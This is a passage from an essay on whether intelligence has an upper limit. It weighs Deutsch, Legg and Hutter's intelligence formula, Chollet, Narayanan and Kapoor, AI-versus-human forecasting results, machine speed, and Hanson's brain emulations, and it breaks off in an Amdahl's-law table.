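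Aaronson's later remarks fit this reading. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the psychologist Steven Pinker compares superintelligence to Superman's powers, which people can imagine and would recognise but which correspond to no real phenomenon. Aaronson asks him to imagine something as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an average person, in understanding and insight and not just in memory or calculating speed. He asks why the human brain would be anywhere near the physical limit, given that it was constrained by the size of the birth canal, the need to move about and a tight energy supply, and that evolution did not optimise it for algebraic number theory. He told Daniel Filan (2023) much the same, adding that the arrival of much more capable problem-solvers would be an enormous deal, as our arrival was for the other animals.

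This is consistent with the slow-motion argument, because an average person might be able to understand everything von Neumann wrote, given enough time, and still not have written it.

### Whether technology would keep people level

Deutsch argues that people can close all such gaps. In his 2019 essay, he calls it a fallacy to worry that AGIs could run on ever better hardware, because the same technology will speed up human thought. When his hosts at Sana suggested an AGI might do decades of thinking in seconds, he said this would simply be an AGI with a fast computer, and that a human can have a fast computer too.

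However, owning a fast computer does not make a person think fast. In the same conversation, Deutsch guesses that language models let him write maybe twice as fast as before, which would do little to close the gap with a machine that thought a thousand times as fast. To match it, people would have to speed up their own brains or add hardware that worked as part of them. Patel objects that human memory and speed may not be so easy to expand, and he seems right. An AI company can add chips to a data centre this month, but surgeons cannot add them to a human brain with a comparable effect.

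One commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* grants that, if better hardware merged slowly and seamlessly with their brain, their future self might come to understand anything. But that self could not come back and explain it all to the present one, just as the commenter could not explain to their kindergarten self what group theory has to do with semiconductors. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols but would have had no idea why. This seems to me about as close as McGinn's and Deutsch's positions will get, because McGinn's closure applies to minds of a given type and Deutsch lets the type change.

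### What paper does for memory

Memory looks like the easier of the two limits to overcome, because paper is a cheap way to extend it. Deutsch likes a remark he attributes to Einstein, that Einstein and his pencil were cleverer than Einstein alone. A sceptic in the forum discussion replies that human memory is still finite, so a limit on how much we can remember may also limit which concepts we can entertain. Another reader answers that we can make more memory whenever we need it.

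They are talking about different kinds of memory. Paper can store any number of facts, but to see how those facts bear on one another, a person has to hold them in their head, where there is little room. Suppose a farmer wants to know whether fertiliser helps. That may depend on how much it rains, and the effect of rain may depend on the soil, and the effect of soil on the kind of crop. If planting time matters too, there are 32 combinations, even if each of the five variables can take only two values. A notebook can easily hold all 32 results, but the pattern they form is much harder to see if no part of it makes sense without the rest. The psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues have estimated that a person can consider at most about four variables together.

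People get around this limit by combining several relations into one concept. A physicist who thinks about momentum doesn't have to think about mass and velocity separately, and an equation lets someone work through a relation between ten quantities one step at a time. Mathematics consists largely of combining relations in this way, so people who can consider only four variables at once may still be able to understand a theory with forty.

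Working through a problem on paper helps only if the problem divides into useful parts, and someone first has to notice where to divide it. A mind that could hold forty variables at once might see the pattern directly, and might also see which concepts were worth forming. As far as I can tell, nobody knows how many important problems can't be divided this way. If there are few, limited working memory mostly slows people down. If there are many, a machine with a large working memory could have an advantage over people that no amount of paper would make up for, even though both would be universal computers.

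### The step from apes to people

People who expect superintelligence often compare humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is in many ways a larger version of a chimpanzee's, yet humans have achieved vastly more, so a similar step beyond the human brain might leave us as far behind as chimpanzees are now. Deutsch thinks the step from apes to humans was the only one of its kind.

Deutsch locates it in a kind of imitation. To copy someone who is making a fire, he argues, you have to guess why they cut a groove in the wood or gather dry kindling, because repeating the movements is not enough. He says no other living ape can copy new and complex behaviour in this way, but our ancestors could before anatomically modern humans existed. The same ability to guess at explanations later made science possible.

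Patel challenged Deutsch with the example of a cat that works out how to open a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping at the handle, which looks like a conjecture and a test. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program that can handle unfamiliar surroundings, as a wolf's program does when it chases a rabbit through a forest it has never seen. Another wolf would do the same in the same circumstances. In his view, telling a frightening story about a wolf takes less sophisticated programming but requires creativity, and no animal can do it.

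I am unsure about this reply. Deutsch needs creativity to be all or nothing, because if a cat had a little, people might also have only a limited amount. But one could attribute almost any clever thing an animal does to "a sophisticated program with no creativity", and it is not clear what a cat would have to do to count as evidence against that explanation.

Another explanation for the gap is mainly cultural. On this view, people differ from apes more in how well they learn from one another than in individual cleverness, and this learning lets knowledge build up over generations. Esther Herrmann and colleagues supported this view in 2007 with a comparison of young children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at dealing with the physical world, but better than both species at dealing with the social one.

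This weakens the argument from apes to superintelligence. If much of our lead over chimpanzees comes from billions of people accumulating knowledge over thousands of years, a somewhat better brain would not automatically produce a second lead of the same size. Both we and a new kind of mind would also start with access to human culture, whereas chimpanzees have hardly any.

Individual ability still matters in the cultural account. Children pick up far more language and customs from the people around them than apes raised in human homes have, because of something in the child's brain. That difference may have been a small change by the standards of evolution, but it had very large effects. The cultural account therefore gives little reason to expect a further small change to have small effects.

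Deutsch's own history of the species also implies that a mind's universality is a poor guide to what it will achieve. He believes that for hundreds of thousands of years people were universal explainers, able to create explanations, but used that ability almost entirely to preserve what their elders knew. In a typical generation, he writes, nobody invented anything. He thinks this was because early societies ruthlessly suppressed new ideas, but the implication holds whether or not he is right about the cause.

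The number of steps is harder to judge because, as Deutsch says, the evolution of our ancestors is the only known case of thought starting up anywhere. McGinn's series of rats, monkeys and people makes it natural to expect a next member, but Aaronson's comparison with Turing machines shows that such a series can end. I suspect that people did cross some threshold beyond which they can follow almost any explanation that someone takes the trouble to give them. I see much less reason to think there is a threshold beyond which all minds are equally good at finding explanations, and the differences among people suggest that there isn't one.

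### Better equipment or better intelligence

In 2026 Deutsch's conclusion reappeared with an argument that relies less on Turing. Researchers who predict superintelligence talk about faster processors, larger memories and copies that share what they learn. According to this argument, these are only better equipment for the same intelligence, just as a crane lifts more than a person can but is still lifting. On this account, there are only eight ways to deal with incomplete information or conflicting demands, and a mind that used them all perfectly could not become more intelligent. The argument also relies on the claim that any expert can explain their subject to a motivated learner, so an answer that nobody could ever explain to us would not count as intelligent.

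This is often a fair complaint about how people argue. *Superintelligence 5* lists the advantages that Bostrom gives digital minds, and the ones he quantifies are in hardware, such as components ten million times faster than neurons and signals that travel about two million times faster. Someone who concludes from those figures that digital minds could have thoughts humans could never have has left out a step.

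The list also includes advantages in software, which are harder to describe as equipment. For example, a digital mind could have powerful dedicated systems, like our visual system, for fields where people have to rely on slow general reasoning. You recognise a friend across the street at once. Given only a printed table of the brightness of each point in the scene, you could in principle work out who was there, but you would need to know what calculation to do, and it might take you years. A mind that saw the structure of a proof or a protein as easily as we see a face would use ordinary neurons or transistors, but it would notice things that we would miss.

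Two minds can have the same ways of dealing with a problem and differ in how well they use them. In chess, beginners and grandmasters choose from the same legal moves, but grandmasters choose better. To establish a ceiling, one would have to show that human thinkers already choose about as well as possible, and the eight ways of dealing with problems are no evidence of that.

The word "equipment" is also too flexible to support the argument. A human brain has more neurons than a chimpanzee's, and as far as anyone knows, the neurons work in much the same way. By the standard of the crane, people would have better equipment than chimpanzees but no more intelligence. We can use the words that way, but then a machine could be as far ahead of us as we are of chimpanzees without counting as more intelligent, and we would still want to know whether to expect such a machine.

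## From 2007: whether intelligence is one quantity and whether it has a ceiling

Anyone who says that a machine is far more intelligent than people needs some idea of what it has more of. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter informally defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this definition into a formula that gives every agent a single score.

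### The Legg-Hutter score

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and a player guesses how many will land heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which wins half the rounds. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change strategy.

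The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, somewhere between 0 and 1.
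- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but does not provide a practical test of it.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, though a polynomial that fits all four numbers can give 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments that are given the most weight.

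The formula heavily favors breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

Two agents can also get the same score without being good at any of the same things. Suppose there are only three environments:

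| | Guessing game | Maze | Card game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | 2 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Weight | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Agent A scores 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2. Agent B scores 0.8 × 1/8 twice, which is also 0.2. The formula rates them as equally intelligent, but they would not be equally useful to someone who needed help with a maze.

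The score also doesn't depend on how long an agent thinks. The environment waits for each move, and Legg and Hutter place no limits on what happens inside the agent. They value fast learning, but they measure it in rounds of play. An agent that answers in a second and one that takes a century get the same score if their answers are the same, so Vinge's prisoner would not score higher with a faster brain. A high score is therefore not proof of quality in the practical sense. An agent might get it by working through billions of possibilities before each move, and a less clever one might do equally well with as much time.

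### Objections to a single scale

Many writers think it is a mistake to measure intelligence on a single scale. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, which few people could do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. But they argue that reducing it to one number requires arbitrary choices about which types of task to include, how much each matters and how to combine the results. If one model gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible model would give it a very different figure. They call AI "strange" because it combines superhuman ability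 with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within the same field. Neither a silly mistake nor an excellent IQ score is therefore enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid arbitrary weights by using program length, but a program's length depends on the programming language, which they call the "reference machine". They point out that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, and they expect this number to be small. But each extra bit halves a weight, so 20 extra bits divide it by about a million. Even one bit can matter. If another machine described the card game in 2 bits and the guessing game in 3, Agent A would score 0.1 and Agent B 0.3.

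*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a December 2026 essay on Notes from the Circus, describes results that Hutter and Jan Leike published in 2015, which show how serious the problem is. With a suitable reference machine, a policy of doing nothing can score almost the maximum, while AIXI, Hutter's theoretically ideal agent, scores almost the minimum. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski also object to the weights, but because they know of no serious grounds for believing that simple environments are more likely than complex ones.

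The main objection on Notes from the Circus is that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts at all. It relies on a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that a true quantity must be additive. Length is additive because two one-metre planks laid end to end are as long as a two-metre plank. Many useful scales are not additive. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which ones scratch which others. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, but diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. IQ likewise ranks people within a population, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. Describing a machine as "100x more intelligent", as Evans does, or 10% more intelligent, as Chalmers does, requires a unit of intelligence, and nobody has supplied one.

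The best evidence that intelligence is one quantity is the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that children who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The pattern has held up for over a century. But in 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that it could also arise without any general intelligence, if separate abilities helped one another develop. Whatever explains the pattern in people, there is little reason to expect it in machines, which develop so differently.

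### Ranking without measuring

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also doubt that intelligence has a single scale, especially across species. They prefer to ask how much power a technology gives people to change their surroundings. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) with a joke from a 2017 paper about "super-sized machines", that the same reasoning would mean no machine could be larger than a person. People can argue about whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a human, since size could mean height, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is still larger than either. Likewise, the group argues, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

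The Legg-Hutter formula can make this reply more precise. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it gets the higher score however the environments are weighted. Mozart doesn't quite meet this condition against a tree shrew, which is better at catching insects, but only very odd weights would give the shrew the higher score. Leike and Hutter's reversals also need a reference machine designed to produce them.

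This seems enough to defend the idea of superintelligence, which only requires a system to far exceed people on nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not justify graphs that plot intelligence against time, because the shape of the curve depends on the choice of units. It also does not help much in comparing people with a system that is well ahead of them at some things and behind at others. There may be no date on which such a system becomes more intelligent than people, though it will pass them at specific tasks, such as chess or translating contracts, on specific dates.

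### Chollet's argument from surroundings

The Legg-Hutter score has a maximum, because neither the rewards nor the weights can add up to more than 1. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, describes machine intelligence as a continuum whose endpoint is "Universal AI", the theoretically best agent. But we can't infer from the existence of a maximum whether people are close to it.

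In a 2017 essay arguing against an intelligence explosion, the AI researcher François Chollet gave reasons to expect limits on what a more intelligent machine could do. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) discusses the essay. Chollet thought that a mind works well only with a body and surroundings that suit it, and gave the example of a human brain in an octopus's body. He noted that IQ predicts achievement only loosely, and concluded that a person's environment puts a hard limit on what their intelligence can accomplish. He argued that most human ability is in our shared tools and culture. He also said that civilisation had improved at a roughly linear pace, and that no intelligent entity had ever designed anything smarter than itself.

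Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied later in 2017 that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, while our world is full of patterns. A mind that finds patterns well can therefore be good at many real tasks. Such a mind would also score well on Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives more weight to simple environments. Yudkowsky also thought that differences in IQ were a poor guide to what a much better mind could do, because all human brains have much the same design. He thought the gap between people and chimpanzees was a better comparison.

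Yudkowsky is right about the theorem. The claim that nothing has designed anything smarter than itself is also weak evidence because, as Morning Coffee points out, one could say the same of any achievement before it first happened. Chollet's point about culture is stronger and resembles the cultural explanation of our lead over apes. But it mainly concerns how fast a system could improve itself and how useful its intelligence would be. A machine could depend on its surroundings and improve slowly, and still end up far more able than any person.

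### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

In March 2026 Chollet claimed more directly that intelligence has a ceiling. He wrote, in a passage the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than to building a taller tower, and said that once a ball is nearly round, further improvement hardly matters.

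Chollet's conversion ratio is roughly how efficiently a mind turns experience into the ability to handle new situations. Suppose the best possible learner would need ten examples to master some task. If a person needs twelve, they are close to the limit, and no machine could learn the task from many fewer. But if a person needs 1,000, a machine could in principle learn it a hundred times as efficiently. Both cases are consistent with an upper bound, so we can't infer from the bound's existence how close people are to it.

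Chollet accepts that clever individuals are not quite at the optimum. He lists other advantages machines will have, including speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these from external tools. That is doubtful for working memory, because paper is a poor substitute for it.

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell agrees with Chollet that intelligence is not a scalar, meaning a single number like height, but thinks most of the rest of the statement is wrong. The first half of the statement does weaken the second, because if intelligence is not one quantity, there is no single ball that could be nearly round. People might be close to the best possible at recognising faces and far from it at reasoning about abstract propositions.

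Smith had suggested something like this a year earlier. He thought people might be near the theoretical maximum in a few specialised abilities, such as finding patterns in sparse data and forming judgements. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, Smith wrote, but would sound like any fairly smart person when deciding where to have lunch. It may not be possible to choose lunch much better than people do. That seems plausible for lunch, where most options are fine, but we can infer little from it about decisions where one option is much better than the others and hard to find.

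Small gains can also matter more than the picture of the ball suggests. If a piece of reasoning has 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins the result, someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, they will succeed more than one time in three, though the difference would barely show on any single step. People check their work, so real differences are usually smaller, but a mind close to the limit on short tasks can still be far from it on long ones.

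### How an error floor works

For Narayanan and Kapoor, the ceiling depends on the task. They accept that AI can far outperform people at chess, but think relatively few real-world tasks are like this. In many others, they argue, chance makes the "irreducible error" high, and people already perform close to that limit.

Take a coin that everyone knows will land heads 70% of the time. The best strategy is to guess heads at every toss, which is wrong 30% of the time, and a superintelligence could do no better. The same applies to forecasters who give probabilities. A common way to score them is to take the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, so that lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives heads a probability p, the average score is

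(p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, one who says 60% has 0.22, and one who says 70% has 0.21. Better reasoning can bring the average error down to 0.21 but no lower.

The floor depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who measured the coin's spin with a high-speed camera might predict the toss correctly far more than 70% of the time, so 0.21 is the floor only for people who know just the coin's bias. An election or a war happens only once, and nobody knows its true probability, so researchers can measure how well forecasters did but have no direct way to find how well anyone could have done.

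### Missing data and chaos

A limit on what a mind can learn from given data is different from a limit on a task, because different data may remove the first. Dominitz and Manski study cases where part of the data is missing. In the US Current Population Survey, more than 40% of income reports are missing. Suppose 40% of people leave the income question blank, and half of those who answer earn over $50,000. The true share earning over $50,000 could be as low as 30%, if nobody who left it blank earns that much, or as high as 70%, if they all do. If the survey asks ten times as many people and 40% still don't answer, the range remains 30% to 70%.

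Researchers can narrow the range only by getting another kind of data, such as tax records, or by assuming something about the people who didn't answer, and greater intelligence can't make that assumption true. Medical trials have a similar gap, because nobody can observe how patients who received one treatment would have done on the other. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI will handle such problems better than people do, and they worry that it may do worse by filling gaps with unjustified assumptions.

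They are right about the survey, but a better mind would not have to accept the data it was given. It might think of the tax records first, or find a cheap way to reach the people who hadn't answered. Much of science is working out what to measure, and that may be one of the tasks where quality matters most.

The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, makes a broader version of this argument. He writes that people know relatively few facts and use reasoning to fill the gaps between them. This works extremely well in mathematics, programming and most administrative work, where the gaps are regular and answers can be checked. But most of what matters depends on complex systems, where even a smarter reasoner still has to learn new facts from the world. Smith adds that in a chaotic system, even plentiful data may not help for long, because tiny measurement errors grow into huge prediction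 errors.

### Why daily life has changed so little

Smith and Sosin want to explain why very capable AI has had modest effects. Smith thinks AGI or even superintelligence is "certainly here", but notes that people still commute, sit at computers and collect their pay, and that productivity growth is decent but not amazing. Sosin suggests spending an hour talking to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, and then talking to your ten smartest friends. He expects you to find Fable smarter, but says superintelligence has turned out to be "incremental".

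An hour's conversation would reveal little about a ceiling. Smith himself says that an hour with Tao talking about restaurants would give no idea of what Tao can do in mathematics. The slow economic effects also reveal little, because they could have other causes. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith also quotes, blames governance and other bottlenecks. If a machine designed an excellent drug today, the drug would still need years of trials before doctors could prescribe it, and during those years the economy would look the same as if the machine had failed.

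Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also relies on slow adoption. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replied that the institutions making these decisions are unusually cautious, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. This dispute is about how quickly people will use what machines can do, and settling it would not show whether human ability is close to a limit.

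Smith himself doesn't think a ceiling on individual intelligence would prevent large gains. One of his reasons is that software is easy to copy.

### Forecasting as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view testable by predicting that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

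The AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It compares doing so to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this is also the speed of light. Forecasting has improved several times. The project suggests that people in 1980 would have placed the limit at professional pundits, and people in 2010 at individual "superforecasters", the unusually accurate people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. The project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, since there may not be much room left for improvement.

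In the comments on the AI Futures Project's reply, the two sides discussed whether human talent shows signs of a limit. If people were close to a limit, the most talented should cluster just below it. One reader thought they do, since Aristotle, Euler and Einstein seem about equally talented although the population grew enormously between them. Another answered that the size of the human pelvis limits the size of all human brains. If that explains the clustering, the limit applies to people but not to data centres.

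The results have since become much closer. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that humans were still ahead, but projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a probable tie on another set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether American states would restrict data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

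The Cup does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, they don't compete as a professional team, and many of the questions are not geopolitical. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a closer comparison, between a team of ten Metaculus professionals and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to be statistically significant. The bot team had trailed by 11.3 and 8.9 points in the last two quarters of 2024, 17.7 and 20.0 in the first two of 2025, and 1.25 in spring 2026. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

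### What a tie can mean

Bots that keep improving will overtake professionals unless the professionals have already reached the floor of irreducible error, in which case the bots will only match them. We would expect a tie at this point either way.

The tie is also less exact than it looks. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which means a gap at least this large would appear by chance 93.5% of the time if the teams were equally good. Together with the gap of 0.26, that implies a margin of error of roughly plus or minus six points. The bots could be several points better or worse than the professionals, and this contest would probably not have detected it.

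Later seasons should help show which explanation is right. If bots built on much stronger models are still only level with the professionals at the end of 2027, after Metaculus's projected date, that will considerably strengthen the case for a ceiling. A clear lead over several seasons, on geopolitical questions and against professional teams, would show that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about this task. They did not say how large a "meaningful" lead would be, so it would help to agree on a figure beforehand.

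Researchers could also use existing forecasts to check whether professionals and bots have reached the floor on error set by the information available to them all. If both had, they would give nearly the same probabilities. Suppose one forecasts 60% and the other 80%. Whatever happens, the squared error of their average forecast, 70%, will be lower than the mean of their two squared errors by 0.2²/4 = 0.01. So if two equally accurate teams often disagree, a simple average will beat both, and neither can have been at the floor. Metaculus says that FutureEval tracks where human and AI forecasts diverge, so this check should be possible.

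Two other pieces of evidence, neither strong, suggest that there is room left. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, August 2026) that AI forecasters still have faults that should be fairly easy to fix, such as failing to read some web pages. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, repeats a founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into about $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Profits on that scale would mean that market prices were some way from the floor. But we hear about winners more than losers, and a bot can make money by being faster, reacting to news a minute before everyone else.

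A ceiling on one type of question need not apply to others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that about a year earlier AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts thought the AIs had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Policymakers often need to forecast what a decision would cause, which is even harder. If a city cuts its police budget, nobody can observe what crime would have been that year without the cut, so the missing data that Dominitz and Manski describe would make it hard even to score the forecasts.

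## From 2016: what speed and numbers alone would achieve

A forecasting program that never beats the best professionals could still answer a question in minutes, and its owner could run ten thousand copies on ten thousand questions. Similarly, machines that never think better than a capable person might still do far more thinking than people do, and finish it sooner. The effect would depend partly on the machines, but at least as much on what share of the world's work is thinking.

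### Neurons and chips

The case for very fast minds usually starts with hardware. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with processors that tick about two billion times a second. He also compared nerve signals, which travel at 120 metres a second or less, with light. *Superintelligence 5* takes its ratios of ten million and two million from these figures. If a mind sped up ten million times, as much as its components, it would do a year's thinking in about three seconds.

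But the brain makes up for its slow parts by having so many of them. Its roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections all work at once. A chip has far fewer parts that can do a comparable job, so it has to process the connections in turn and loses most of the advantage of its faster clock.

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) estimate in a footnote to *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that a second of human thinking takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ calculations. An H100, the Nvidia chip they use as a unit, can do that many in 0.1 to 1 second, so one chip could think one to ten times as fast as a person. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, since nobody knows how much of what neurons do matters for thinking, but even then the speedup would be far below the factor of ten million.

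More chips can make one mind faster, but only up to a point, because the chips have to exchange results, and beyond some number they spend most of their time waiting for data. Most language models also write one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so extra chips can't produce the end of an answer before the beginning is written.

### How fast current models are

Measured speeds are much lower than the hardware ratios would suggest. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 62 tokens a second for the model Anthropic released in September 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* gives 71 for an OpenAI model from the same month. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so 62 tokens a second is roughly 2,800 words a minute.

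Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put an advanced typist at 120 words a minute and a comfortable lecture at 160. Adults read silently at about 240, according to a 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert. The model therefore writes about 23 times as fast as the typist types, 17 times as fast as the lecturer speaks and 12 times as fast as adults read. Its advantage in reading is much larger. A person needs about seven hours to read a book of 100,000 words, while Genewein and colleagues point out that current models can take in several books in seconds.

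Zheng and Meister also measure human speed in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so a typist who hits ten keys a second produces about 10 bits a second. They find similar rates in very different activities. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studies it for about 5.5 seconds and must identify one arrangement out of 2⁶⁵, or about 12 bits a second. People memorise binary digits at 5 bits a second and read at 28 to 45. At the same one bit per character used for the typist, Claude Fable 5.1 produces about 230 bits a second.

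These figures do not measure speed of thought. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the human figure counts only what changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard they press it. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then chooses one of 30 legal moves has produced about five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, though the player may have been thinking hard the whole time. Tokens per second are similarly misleading, because a model may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers.

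The time a model takes to finish a whole job is more informative. In November 2026, the highest-scoring model on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* averaged 41.5 minutes per test task, while the quickest in the company's *Comparison of Models*, a smaller model on a low setting, took 0.6 minutes. Waiting for other software also takes time. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a test of ordinary computer use, down from about 75 for an earlier model.

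Artificial Analysis reports that leading models are about 100 times faster than human experts on certain professional tasks. OpenAI, which designed the test, has warned that this comparison leaves out the time people spend instructing the model and checking its work. Current AI is therefore perhaps ten to a hundred times faster than people at work it can do unaided, but the advantage is smaller when a person has to read the result.

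Zheng and Meister expect much more. They call machines a species that operates at higher rates. But they confuse speed with ability when they think it is clear that machines will excel at every task people now do simply because their computing power doubles every two years.

### Hanson's world of fast copies

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the fullest description of a world whose minds are fast and numerous but only slightly smarter than ours. Hanson imagines that engineers scan human brains in fine detail and run models of them, which he calls "ems", on computers. An em remembers the life of the person scanned and thinks about as well as that person did. Nobody understands the models well enough to redesign them, so ems improve only a little on the people they came from.

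Because the parts of a brain work in parallel, twice as much hardware can run an em about twice as fast. Over a very wide range of speeds, an hour's worth of an em's thinking therefore costs about the same whether it takes an hour or a few seconds, so each em can run at the speed that suits its job. Hanson guesses that a typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a person. An em that operates heavy machinery would run more slowly, because the machinery couldn't keep up, and a retired em might slow down a great deal to save money.

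At a thousand times human speed, an em gets a year of experience in less than nine hours, but communication delays also feel a thousand times longer. Light takes about 0.037 seconds to travel from London to New York and back, which would feel like 37 seconds to the em. Two ems would have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to talk without noticeable pauses. This is one reason Hanson puts most of them in a few dense cities.

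Copying changes even more than speed does. An employer who finds an excellent lawyer can make ten thousand copies of her by the afternoon, so Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. Competition among the copies pushes wages down to about the cost of hardware, energy and cooling. A busy em can make a copy that works on one task for a few hours and then ends or retires. Vinge worried that a fast mind would eventually repeat itself like a tape loop. Hanson's ems also lose flexibility with age, but employers replace them with younger copies. The world economy, which has been doubling about every 15 years, might double every month or so. Ordinary people can't compete with ems for jobs, so they live on whatever they own.

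The world Hanson describes requires no ideas beyond human ability, yet it differs more from the present than the present does from the Middle Ages. If his reasoning is even roughly right, AI that is no cleverer than us could still change the world a great deal.

However, this reasoning assumes that ems are complete people who can take over every job. Language models have come first, and they share only some of the properties that Hanson relied on. They are just as easy to copy, but speed costs extra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token, whereas by Hanson's rule the price per token would stay the same. This is only weak evidence, because prices may not reflect costs. More importantly, current AI is jagged, meaning that it does some tasks much better than others. As long as people have to do part of a job, the whole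 job can't go a thousand times faster.

### When thinking is only part of the work

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting to see how patients respond. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the nine years shrink to a little over three days, but the year of waiting remains, so the project goes about 9.9 times faster. If thinking had taken only five of the ten years, the project would still take just over five years and go about twice as fast.

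The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967. In what people now call Amdahl's law, p is the share of the original time that can speed up and s is how many times faster that part becomes:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
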